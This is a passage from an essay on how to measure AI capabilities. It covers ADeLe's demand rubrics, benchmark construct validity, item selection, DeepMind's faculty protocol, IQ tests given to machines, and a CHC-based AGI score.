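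The raters had also helped write the paper, so their agreement does not show how well outsiders would understand the rubrics. Agreement also cannot show that a definition is correct, because careful raters would agree even if a rubric mistakenly treated long words as a sign of spatial demand.

### Are two concepts really one?

Two definitions can both be clear and still describe the same thing. ADeLe treats two concepts as redundant if no one could construct an item with a high level on one scale and a low level on the other. In the false-belief story about Sally and Anne, Sally looks for her marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it. Understanding the story may require level 4 in modelling other minds but no quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs may require level 4 in logical reasoning without involving anyone's beliefs.

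This test does not depend on how often such items occur. Two demands can rise together in nearly every existing benchmark even though someone could easily write an item that separates them. A low correlation between two demands suggests that separating items already exist, but a high correlation does not prove that one of the demands is redundant. Most correlations across ADeLe's items were low or moderate. The two above 0.8 both involved "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", so that scale most needs items that separate it from others.

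However, the test is easy to pass. Some junctions require a driver to judge a gap between lorries and others a gap between bicycles, so an item can be high on one and zero on the other, but hardly anyone would call these separate abilities. The test can show that two concepts aren't synonyms, but not that both belong on the list. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's rule is more useful here because it concerns systems rather than items. If some system could judge gaps between lorries well but not gaps between bicycles, that would be a reason to distinguish the two.

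### Eighteen abilities reduced to eight

Prunty and colleagues ran into both disagreement and overlap when they applied 18 rubrics to nearly 20,000 items from existing benchmarks. Their two raters were language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers dropped an ability if the raters' rank correlation and chance-corrected agreement were both below 0.30.

| | Rank correlation | Ratings within one level of each other |
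|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.81 | 88% |
| Working memory | 0.39 | 77% |
| Attention and inhibitory control (dropped) | 0.09 | 79% |
| Prospective memory (dropped) | −0.03 | 82% |

Prospective memory is remembering to do something one had planned, such as stopping for petrol on the way home. The models' ratings were usually within one level of each other on both dropped abilities, but the models almost entirely disagreed about which items demanded more. An index of how close ratings are, such as r_WG, can hide this disagreement. If all the larger disagreements about attention were exactly two levels, r_WG would be about 0.78, above the 0.7 that researchers generally regard as good.

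It is unclear from the figures whether the problem lay in the concepts, the rubrics or the items. Nearly every task requires some focus, so "focusing on the task at hand" gives raters little basis for a rating, whereas ADeLe's rubric mentions distractors and search areas that they can look for. A model answers an ordinary benchmark question at once, so it has little opportunity to forget an intention. Dropping the two abilities was reasonable, since evaluators can't estimate an ability from demands that nobody can rate consistently. But a system that forgets its instructions halfway through a job would still cause problems at work.

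Prunty and colleagues then had 16 abilities, but items that demanded more of one ability often demanded more of others too. This makes it hard to estimate the abilities separately. If every item that demands planning demands just as much spatial reasoning, a failure could come from weakness in either. They therefore grouped abilities whose demands were strongly correlated. Language, object permanence, semantic memory and episodic memory remained separate, and the other 12 formed four groups.

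| Merged ability | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Social cognition | Theory of mind; emotion perception and empathy |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning; functional perception (seeing what things could be used for) |
| Information integration and control | Working memory; cognitive flexibility; metacognition; perception and pattern recognition |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning; procedural memory; mental simulation; spatial reasoning and navigation |

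Each merged demand is the average of the demands it combines. An item with a spatial demand of 4 and no demand for planning, procedural memory or mental simulation would therefore get a 1 for "action planning and simulation", as would an item with a very low demand for all four. A system with poor spatial ability might fail the first item and pass the second, and a reader could not tell why from the merged scale.

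Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that demands for two abilities can be correlated even when the abilities are different, since one task may require both. Their example is a driver with excellent spatial reasoning but no procedural memory, yet the merged list puts these two abilities under one heading. They are also separate by ADeLe's test, because judging whether a sofa will fit through a doorway demands spatial reasoning but no learned routine.

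The merging is therefore better evidence about the items than about the concepts. For example, the battery includes 1,413 text-navigation items, which plausibly demand planning and spatial reasoning together. The language models that rated the items may also have contributed, if they tended to rate hard items high on every ability. Different items or raters could have produced different groups.

Some of the groups may still turn out to be useful. Google DeepMind's researchers, for instance, also group several social abilities as social cognition, though they treat it as a combination of other faculties. To find out whether planning and spatial reasoning belong together, evaluators would have to write items that require one without the other. Scheduling a week of meetings requires planning but hardly any spatial reasoning, and the sofa puzzle does the reverse. If systems always did equally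 well on both kinds of item, a single scale would lose little information, at least for those systems. A system that could reliably schedule the meetings but not place the sofa would be a good reason to separate the two abilities again.

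## How are tasks chosen to represent an ability?

Far more test items fit a definition of spatial ability than any system could attempt. Judging a gap in traffic, reading a map, remembering a route and fitting boxes into a van may all require the ability, and each can be easy or hard. The evaluator has to choose a sample based on what it should represent.

A set of test items could represent the content of the concept, with some items for every part of its definition. It could instead represent the range of demands, with enough items at each level, or the situations in which people use the ability, with most items drawn from the most common situations. An evaluator with room for 100 items might choose very different items depending on which of these the set is meant to represent.

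| What the sample represents | A possible set of 100 items |
|---|---|
| Content | 25 each on gaps in traffic, maps, remembered routes and loading a van |
| Range of demands | 20 at each demand level from 1 to 5 |
| Situations in an ordinary week of driving | 60 at level 1, 25 at level 2, 10 at level 3, 4 at level 4 and 1 at level 5 |

If most drivers use a navigation device, the sample of ordinary driving will contain hardly any routes driven from memory, although they are part of the concept. The sample also has only one item at level 5, which gives almost no information about how a system handles very hard junctions. Twenty items at that level would give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 11 percentage points if the success rate were 50%.

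The set with equal numbers of items at each level is more flexible because its results can be reweighted. Suppose a system succeeds on 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% of the items at levels 1 to 5. The plain average is 50%, but weighting the results by how often each level occurs in ordinary driving gives 77%, a better estimate of how the system would do in an ordinary week. The set that matches ordinary driving can't be reweighted to give equal weight to each level, because its single level 5 item is too little to estimate the success rate there. Reweighting also assumes that test items resemble ordinary driving in other respects, such as the weather, so it can't fully replace a test in real traffic.

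### Content validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes content validity as whether a task's content represents all important aspects of what the task should measure. Experts can judge this before any system is tested by comparing the items with the definition of the ability.

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two general faults in tests. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a test of spatial ability might consist only of junctions. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Small print on a map can make a test too hard for people with poor eyesight, and printing only the correct route in bold can make it too easy.

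Broadening a test to cover more of an ability can also make it depend more on other abilities. For example, adding items about loading a van covers more of spatial ability, but if the items describe the boxes in words, the test also requires more reading.

Exams written for people may leave out something that matters for machines. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark that reuses these questions can't predict how well language models will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for them.

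### How researchers choose benchmark items

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

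| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Selects at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Selects all its items because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

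Of the definitions given, 47.8% were of something contested, such as "harmlessness". The share of benchmarks that used convenient items is less clear, because the review gives 27.0% once as the share that used them at all and once as the share that combined them with other items. The total is therefore either 27% or about 39%.

These percentages describe what researchers reported, which is only a rough guide to how good their benchmarks are. A benchmark may have high construct validity even if its designers never discuss the subject, and a written justification may be unconvincing. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and their chance-corrected agreement on the 46 articles that two people reviewed was moderate, at 0.52. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not describe those in product announcements.

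Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that phenomenon, build a representative set of items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (the presence of test items in training data), compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Bean and colleagues then apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its creators wrote new problems from varied starting points, which helps make the set representative. They said that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would like to know how much each problem relies on each skill. The problems also require arithmetic. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator, but other evaluators might not, so two published scores could differ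 for that reason alone. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression and having the scoring program calculate the result.

They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that its connection to logical reasoning in general needs more explanation. How well a set of items supports a claim therefore depends on which ability the claim is about.

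### Sensitivity and specificity

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* compares the content of existing benchmarks with what their designers wanted to measure. It uses the ADeLe rubrics to rate every item in 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, mostly from the 2024 proceedings of AI conferences. Each benchmark's demand profile shows how many of its items fall at each level of each of the 18 scales.

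On several scales, most benchmarks did not demand the ability at all (level 0), and the few that did mainly used items of intermediate difficulty (around levels 3 and 4). Spatial reasoning and modelling other minds were at level 0 in most benchmarks, so averaging all 20 would reveal little about either ability, even with many thousands of items.

The researchers judge a benchmark by its sensitivity and specificity, terms that have different meanings in medical testing. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if it has enough items at different levels of demand for that ability, and specific if its items demand little else.

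TimeQA, which tests reasoning about time, lacks sensitivity because its demands are uniformly low and cover a narrow range. A benchmark with only easy items can make systems with different abilities look much more alike than they are. On the logistic curve with an intercept of 0, for example, systems with abilities of 4 and 5 would succeed on 88% and 95% of items at level 2, a difference of 7 percentage points, but on 27% and 50% of items at level 5, a difference of 23 points.

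Easy items are a problem only if they don't suit the claim the benchmark is meant to support. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 simple prompts that Google DeepMind launched in November 2026 to test whether models answer everyday questions correctly every time. Easy prompts suit that purpose, but they would not show how hard a question the models can answer.

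The Civil Service Examination benchmark lacks specificity. Its designers present it as a test of logical reasoning, but the items also make considerable demands on almost every other ability ADeLe rates, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. If two systems reason equally well, the one that knows more about law or history might score higher.

An extra demand distorts scores most when it varies between items or when some systems can't meet it. If every item requires the reading level of a ten-year-old, and every system reads much better than that, the demand hardly affects the scores. But if some items require a lawyer's reading level, the scores reflect reading ability as well as reasoning. A benchmark can therefore be usefully specific even if its items make other demands, as long as those demands stay well below what the systems can do.

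Combining benchmarks can improve sensitivity because together they cover more levels, but averaging their scores reduces specificity because the average mixes more demands. The ADeLe paper suggests selecting individual items from different benchmarks instead, which is possible because all the items are rated on the same scales. Items that models fail for the same reason provide much less information than the same number of different items. The paper's supplement cites a study by Siska and colleagues, who found that models' results on a benchmark's items are correlated and that accounting for this can change the models' ranking.

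### What 14 benchmarks claim to measure

In its technical blog, the ADeLe Team compares the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with those they actually measure according to the demand ratings. A chart lists the relevant scales for each benchmark, sorted into "claimed, not measured", "claimed and measured" and "measured, not claimed", along with a percentage.

| Benchmark | Scales listed | Percentage |
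|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 5 | 40% |
| Omni-Math | 6 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | 8 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 6 | 17% |
| Math | 6 | 17% |
| Nine others, including Civil Service Examination and TimeQA | 2 to 6 | 0% |

The blog doesn't define the percentages, but they are all consistent with dividing the number of scales both claimed and measured by the number listed. SciBench's 40% would then be two scales out of five. The chart lists logical reasoning, applied sciences and social sciences for the Civil Service Examination. If this is the rule, the exam's 0% means that logical reasoning was claimed but not measured.

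The items do demand logical reasoning, so "measured" presumably also requires a wide enough range of levels. A score of 0% would then mean only that the benchmark fails a strict test of sensitivity for every ability its designers claimed, even if every item demands those abilities.

The percentages also depend on how finely ADeLe divides abilities. Four of SciBench's five scales are kinds of knowledge. If ADeLe had a single scale for knowledge, SciBench would have two scales instead of five, and its percentage would rise to at least 50% without any change to its items. The researchers had to translate the designers' claims into ADeLe's scales, and some abilities, such as reasoning about time, have no scale of their own. The chart is useful for finding benchmarks that need a closer look, but the percentages are a poor basis for ranking them.

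### Familiarity, bundling and guessing

A benchmark may place the right demands on a system and still give misleading scores because its items are familiar, combine many simple steps or are easy to guess. ADeLe rates items for these features on its atypicality, volume and unguessability scales.

Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers compete on one benchmark, they keep the techniques that suit it, and scores rise partly for that reason. This can happen even if no model has seen the benchmark's items in training. When other researchers tested models on new problems similar to GSM8K's, the models did significantly worse, probably because of contamination (the presence of benchmark items in training data). To limit contamination, designers can keep some items secret, generate new ones with a program, or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers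 find the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

Combining several easy problems into one item, scored as correct only if every answer is right, can lower a score a lot. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right, with independent errors, will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time, so its score on such sets understates its arithmetic ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* calls this "amalgamation" and describes it as a recurrent way of making benchmarks harder. Scoring each addition separately would avoid the problem, but the combined score is useful if the evaluator wants to know how long the model can work without a mistake.

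Guessing has the opposite effect. If a model can solve a share q of the items and guesses at random among k options on the rest, its expected score is

$$\text{score} = q + \frac{1-q}{k}$$

A model that can solve 60% of the items would score 70% with four answer options, 64% with ten and 60% with none. These scores assume that the model guesses at random on the remaining items. A model that can rule out some of the options would gain more from guessing.

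Across ADeLe's items, length and unfamiliarity correlate strongly with the other demands, so removing every long or unfamiliar item from a benchmark would also remove many of the items that require the most reasoning. It is better to write the missing combinations, such as short items that require difficult reasoning and long items that require little. Results on these would show whether a model fails because of the reasoning or the length.

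### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set five criteria for the tasks that test each of their ten faculties. The tasks should target specific abilities, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. Evaluators should keep the items private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The items should range from easy to hard for people, and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. Each faculty also needs tasks with different structures and formats, such as multiple choice and open answers, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower the scores.

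These criteria cover specificity, sensitivity and familiarity, and varying the format helps reduce the effect of guessing. They do not cover bundling, so a set of tasks could satisfy all five criteria and still underestimate a system that occasionally slips on long items.

Under the protocol, evaluators first run the system on the tasks, then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty and combine the results into a profile.

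Evaluators need a single score for each faculty. The simplest method that Burnell and colleagues mention is to aggregate the scores on the faculty's tasks, so the choice of tasks also determines how much each part of the faculty counts. If eight of the ten attention tasks involve searching and only two involve noticing something unexpected, the attention score will mostly reflect searching. Burnell and colleagues also mention statistical models that could give more robust scores. They ask evaluators to report the uncertainty due to the quality of the tasks, how well the tasks isolate the faculty, and the randomness of AI systems' answers.

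Tools can change which ability a task measures. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, since that is how people will use it. But if the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches. They leave evaluators to resolve this problem for each task.

Many of the necessary tasks don't exist yet. In March 2026, Google DeepMind started a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes and planned to publish the results on 1 June.

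GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), an announcement by the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. In GAUGE, a model answers questions about mathematics, logic and facts and reports how confident it is. The test also checks whether the model declines to answer when it is unsure. Its creators tested eight models, but the announcement gives none of the results.

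The design partly avoids the problem of specificity. A model that knows little mathematics will get more questions wrong, but it can still do well on metacognition if it recognises which questions it can't answer. However, the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If a model is rightly confident about every question, it has no reason to decline any of them, so the test can't show whether it would decline a question it couldn't answer.

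### Pure items and realistic items

A pure item would demand only one ability, so a failure would have only one likely explanation. The ADeLe paper found very few such items in existing benchmarks. Every written question requires some reading, and most interesting questions require some knowledge. An evaluator can write purer items by removing the demands on other abilities, but those items may look nothing like the work people want a system to do.

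A failure on a realistic task can have several causes. Bean and colleagues give the example of writing a correct database query from a request in ordinary language. Success at this is directly useful to an employer, but a failure could come from misreading the request, not knowing the query language or reasoning badly about the data. Burnell and colleagues therefore want both targeted tasks, which help to explain failures, and tests on real work, which help people decide whether to use the system.

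One compromise between the two is to keep an item only if the intended demand is at least as high as every other demand. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this rule left 3,785 of ADeLe's 16,108 items. The rule reduces the confusion between abilities, but other demands can still be as high as the intended one, so a failure on a level 4 item could come from another demand at level 4.

Another compromise is to measure the unwanted demand separately. Bean and colleagues suggest that if a benchmark requires facts it isn't meant to test, the evaluator should first ask the model for those facts directly. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 reasoning questions correctly, and in 20 of the 30 it fails, it didn't know a necessary fact. Leaving out those 20 questions raises its score to 70 out of 80, or about 88%. This is a fairer estimate of its reasoning, although questions about well-known facts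 may also be easier in other ways.

### An item set for object permanence

Suppose an evaluator wants to test object permanence in a model that can handle text, video and simulated rooms. They define it as the ability to track the existence and location of an object that the model can't currently perceive. This definition excludes recognising the object, remembering long sequences and predicting how a ball will bounce. It also excludes tracking an object's colour, which other researchers might include, so the evaluator should say that the test covers only existence and location.

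The demand should rise as the model gets less direct evidence of where the object is. Jean Piaget's studies of infants suggest an order for the items, because children learn to find an object they watched someone hide before they learn to work out where it went when it was moved inside a closed container. In each item below, the question is where the ball is.

| Demand level | Main item | Control item with a different answer |
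|---|---|---|
| 0 | A ball lies on a table, beside a cup. | The ball lies on a chair. |
| 1 | Someone puts the cup over the ball. | Someone puts the cup down next to the ball. |
| 2 | Someone puts the cup over the ball and slides the cup across the table. | The ball rolls out before the cup moves. |
| 3 | The cup, with the ball inside, passes behind a screen and comes out empty. | The ball rolls out before the cup reaches the screen. |
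| 4 | The cup passes behind two screens. It still holds the ball between them, but is empty at the end. | The cup is already empty between the screens. |

A model that always answers "under the cup" would fail many of these items. The evaluator could also repeat levels 1 to 4 with a glass cup and glass screens, so that the events are the same but the ball stays visible and the items don't require object permanence. A model that fails both versions probably has trouble following the events, while one that fails only when the ball is hidden more likely lacks object permanence at that level. The evaluator should state in the written versions that the ball stays visible, since earlier models sometimes overlooked that the contents of a transparent bag can be seen.

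Each level would appear as a written story, a video, and a simulated room in which the model has to fetch the ball. These formats require reading, vision and navigation respectively. If the model starts to fail at the same level in all three, the most likely reason is a limit in its grasp of object permanence. If it fails only in the videos, the evaluator should first check its vision. With 20 scenes for each level and format, there would be 300 main items, 300 controls and 240 glass versions.

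Tricks with cups and balls are common in stories and videos, so many of the scenes should use other objects, such as a key in an envelope or a kitten in a box. The evaluator would keep the scenes unpublished and give credit only when the model gets both the main item and its control right. If each item has five plausible places for the object, random guessing would earn credit 4% of the time.

Adding ten more cups to create a level 5 would mostly test memory, and level 4 already requires some logical reasoning. If a model reliably passes level 4, the evaluator should report that the model reached the top of the test and look for harder items that depend on object permanence itself.

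The test would also need a separate set of realistic items, such as dashcam videos in which a cyclist disappears behind a parked van and the model has to decide whether to pull out. A model that correctly infers the cyclist is still there but misjudges when they will reappear would pass the cup test and fail the driving items. Another model may do well on the driving items because it always waits near parked vans, and then fail at level 1 of the cup test.

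## Do tests made for people measure the same abilities in AI systems?

An evaluator could give the model a test that psychologists wrote for people instead of writing several hundred items about cups and balls. Psychologists have been improving such tests for over a century and have a lot of evidence about what the scores predict. *IQ test result advanced AI machine matches four year old childs score* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) describes an IQ test as a set of questions and a database of earlier results. A psychologist can use the database to find, for instance, that a person with 31 correct answers did better than 84% of adults. If an AI system's score meant the same thing, evaluators could compare the system with people immediately.

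### Psychometric AI and Detterman's challenge

In 1973, AI pioneer Allen Newell suggested building a single program that could take a standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). The program would have to follow the instructions for each part as well as do the tasks. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Bringsjord and Schimanski, 2003) went further and proposed that AI should consist largely of work like this, which it called Psychometric AI.

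*Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) first defines an agent as intelligent if and only if it does extremely well on every intelligence test that psychologists have established and validated. Hardly any human would meet this definition. The paper's improved definition requires at least solid performance, but on a wider range of tests, including tests of creativity and mechanical ability.

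The wide range of tasks is meant to answer Fischler and Firschein's 1987 objection that programmers would have to prepare a machine specially for each task in an IQ test. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved puzzles about geometric shapes of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", but a program that can only do this is no use for the rest of a broad test. The WAIS, for instance, includes questions asked in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber rather than plastic.

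After IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, invited AI researchers to enter a computer for an IQ test. He offered to construct a new battery of tests with other intelligence researchers. At the first level of the challenge, programmers could give the computer data and add algorithms to organise it afterwards. At the second level, they had to supply all the algorithms before the computer received any data, and the computer had to organise the information itself, as people do. Detterman said that only a computer that passed the second level could be called truly intelligent, and he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

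### A short program with a nearly average IQ

In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that someone already had. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) explain how the program mentioned earlier worked in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. It used about 960 lines of Perl code to identify the type of question from keywords and then apply a rule for that type. Given the sequence 7, 10, 13, 16, it could check whether the numbers rose by a constant amount and answer 19. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words.

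| Test | The program's IQ score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all 12 | 96.27 |

Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 paper lists nine common types of question, and the program could handle only three: continuing a sequence of numbers, continuing a sequence of letters, and finding letters that complete words. For questions it couldn't handle, such as those with pictures, they gave it the average score for guessing, which is a fifth of a point when there are five options. They also reformatted most of the questions by hand. For example, they changed "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt" in a puzzle whose answer is two letters that end one word and begin another, such as "se" for "wise" and "sent".

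Sanghi and Dowe write that readers might conclude either that the program is intelligent or that IQ tests are easy to automate. Dowe was clearer nine years later, when he and Hernández-Orallo wrote that the purpose "was not to show that the program was intelligent", but to show that conventional IQ tests are not for machines. They call it a toy program that took a quarter of a semester's work by an undergraduate.

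The experiment refutes the idea that any system with a roughly average IQ score must have roughly average human intelligence. A person who scored 96 could almost certainly hold a conversation and plan a shopping trip, and this program could do neither. But the experiment doesn't show that every intelligence test is so easy to pass. The tests came from sources such as a Penguin book and several websites, and the program did badly on some of them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that it passed tests it had not seen beforehand, which they consider closer to Detterman's second level. That seems generous, because the program's developers had already studied the types of question and written rules for them.

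Detterman and his colleagues could have defeated the program by choosing questions it had no rule for. Programmers would then have added rules, and the psychologists would have had to find new questions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites have used to keep out automated programs. Such a test distinguishes humans from machines as long as machines fail it, but that doesn't make it a good measure of intelligence. Benchmarks may be poor measures of intelligence for the same reason if their designers keep only the items that current models fail.

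### When the same score means different things

To compare people and AI systems by their scores, evaluators need measurement invariance, which means that the relation between ability and score is the same in both groups. In symbols,

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}, \text{group}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability})$$

If a test measures the same ability in people and machines, a person and a machine with equal ability should have the same expected score. Hernández-Orallo writes that tests designed for human adults lack this property when given to non-humans, and even when given to children. Psychologists write separate questions and collect separate results for different age groups, because a test for adults would reveal little about four-year-olds' abilities.

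Suppose a map test measures spatial ability well in people. One group of AI systems saw half the items and their answers in training, and gets all of those items right. Another group can't read half the maps and gets no points for them. On the remaining items, both groups do as well as people with the same spatial ability.

| Spatial ability | People | AI systems that know half the answers | AI systems that can't read half the maps |
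|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| High | 80% | 90% | 40% |

A map-based test of spatial ability can rank people correctly and rank AI systems correctly, even though the same score indicates different levels of ability in the two groups. A score of 80% might indicate high ability in a person but only medium ability in a system that can already answer half the questions from memory, while 40% might indicate low ability in a person but high ability in a system that can't read half the maps. Evidence that the test works for people, or even that it ranks AI systems correctly, is therefore not enough to justify comparing people's scores with those of AI systems.

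One model's training data may include every item on a test and another's may include none, so evaluators might need a separate conversion table for each model to correct for this advantage. A single table could work if all AI systems had the same advantage.

Results on individual items can reveal that a system already knows some of the answers. If it knows the answers to half the items and scores 80% overall, it gets 100% on that half and 60% on the other, while a person with the same score should do about equally well on both. Psychologists call this pattern differential item functioning. To find it, evaluators need the result for each item and some idea of which items to compare.

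*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) discusses studies that gave language models personality questionnaires written for people. Reversing the order of the questions, which would hardly affect a person's answers, could change a model's answers substantially. Hernández-Orallo describes a similar problem with fourth-grade science exams. No AI system came close to passing one in 2016. Three years later some did well, but minor changes to the questions could still make them fail. A good mark was therefore weaker evidence of scientific understanding than it would have been for a child.

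### Correlations depend on who takes the tests

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to be correlated. A test's g loading is the strength of its correlation with the general factor of intelligence. Psychologists calculate it from a population's results, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object that there is no standard population of machines. An engineer can build a machine that solves the hard items and fails the easy ones, so even an item's difficulty depends on which machines the researchers include.

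They also show that a test's g loading in people poorly predicts whether machines can do it. Arithmetic has a relatively low g loading, and computers are good at it. Completing a series has a very high g loading, but the short Perl program could do that too. Reading distorted letters presumably has a low g loading, yet it was hard for machines at the time.

Researchers treat processing speed as an indicator of intelligence in people, but the correlation between the two might reverse in language models. Wang and colleagues point out that models with fewer parameters are typically faster without being more intelligent, so a speed test could give a model a higher score just for being small.

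Scores on different tests correlate among language models, and in Ilić and Gignac's study the correlations were stronger than is usual among people. A general factor may therefore be useful for describing these models, but evaluators have to establish what it predicts from the models' own results. A correlation between two tests among language models is weak evidence of how robots or chess programs would perform on them.

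### An AGI score based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition uses CHC theory, which psychologists derived from human test scores. An AI system's score has ten components, each worth up to 10%, and a system that scored 100% would count as AGI. Most components divide into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, gives 2% each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

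| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

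GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of adults. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the figure doesn't describe the best current systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task a system must solve instead of a fixed dataset. Anyone can assess a system by hand and add the best evaluations available at the time. Without a fixed dataset, it is harder for developers to train a model on the exact test items, but two evaluators who choose different items may get different scores.

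GPT-5 scores 9% for general knowledge but 0% for storing new information. People acquire general knowledge by storing what they learn, so a person with these scores would probably have lost the ability to form new memories later in life. GPT-5 acquired its knowledge in training, so a good knowledge score is no evidence that it can remember what a user told it last week. The framework tests storage separately, so it doesn't rely on a link between knowledge and storage that holds only for people.

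The total score does not show such gaps. A system that scored 9% out of a possible 10% on every component would total 90%, and so would one that scored 10% on nine components but could not store new information. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the components equally to emphasise breadth, but the total also depends on how they divide the abilities. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics were combined into one component, and the eight resulting components were weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 47%. If speed were left out and the other nine components were kept separate, it would score 60%.

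Hernández-Orallo and Vold left speed out of their list of abilities, and Wang and colleagues doubt that it is relevant to an AI system's intelligence. CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, so even strong evidence for it does not show that the same ten components are the best way to describe a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and refer readers to other work for its limitations. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation, so an employer would need other evidence to decide whether GPT-5 could do a job.

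### Two ways to misjudge an unfamiliar system

People who judge a machine's results by human standards can give it too much credit. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* compares photos of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all apparently smiling. The baby is probably happy, but in monkeys this expression means terror, and the robot is only moving its face as programmed. People can make the same mistake with a language model if they assume its fluent answer must come from the understanding that would produce it in a person.

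A test made for people can also miss an ability that a system has, because the system doesn't show it in the expected way. Infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, so Jean Piaget concluded that they lack object permanence. Many later researchers argued that these infants know the toy is still there, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. The risk of this mistake is greater with systems that are less like us. Sanghi and Dowe note that even an intelligent extraterrestrial would probably struggle with an English-language IQ test.

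An evaluator may also dismiss a correct answer because the method behind it seems strange. For example, some of the rules that models gave for the ConceptARC puzzles relied on the numbers that stood for the colours. Such a rule may stop working if someone assigns different numbers to the same colours, which is a reason to count it as a failure. Doing so just because people would use a different method would be unfair. If a strange method kept working after every change that shouldn't matter, an evaluator who wanted to predict performance would have little reason to reject it.

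*Defining Intelligence* concludes that current evidence points more to artificial achievement and expertise than to artificial intelligence. "Achievement" fairly describes a system that does well only on material resembling its training data. But the fact that a system acquired its abilities through training is not reason enough to withhold the word "intelligence", since people also learn many of theirs.

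### Tests for AI and comparison with people

In her essay summarising a 2025 lecture, Mitchell criticises evaluators who give AI systems IQ tests, college entrance exams or medical licensing exams. These tests rely on assumptions about people that may not hold for systems that can memorise far more, piece together answers from similar questions, or exploit accidental patterns in the items. This is partly why she draws her principles for testing machines largely from research on babies and animals, where scientists already have to work without these assumptions.

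Wang and colleagues expect that AI will also need tests for constructs that differ from the human ones. They would define emotional intelligence for an AI system as recognising, understanding and responding to human emotions, leaving out awareness of its own emotions. Another example is confabulation. AI systems often make things up, but confabulation in people occurs mainly with certain neurological conditions, so a test designed for healthy adults would have little reason to cover it.

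A test that only AI systems take can't show whether a system is better than the person who does the job now. Google DeepMind's protocol therefore gives the same tasks to adults and reports the percentage of them that the system outperforms. Hernández-Orallo also prefers percentiles to the common practice of treating the human average as the threshold for "human-level" performance, but he warns that percentiles make each test's influence depend on how much people vary.

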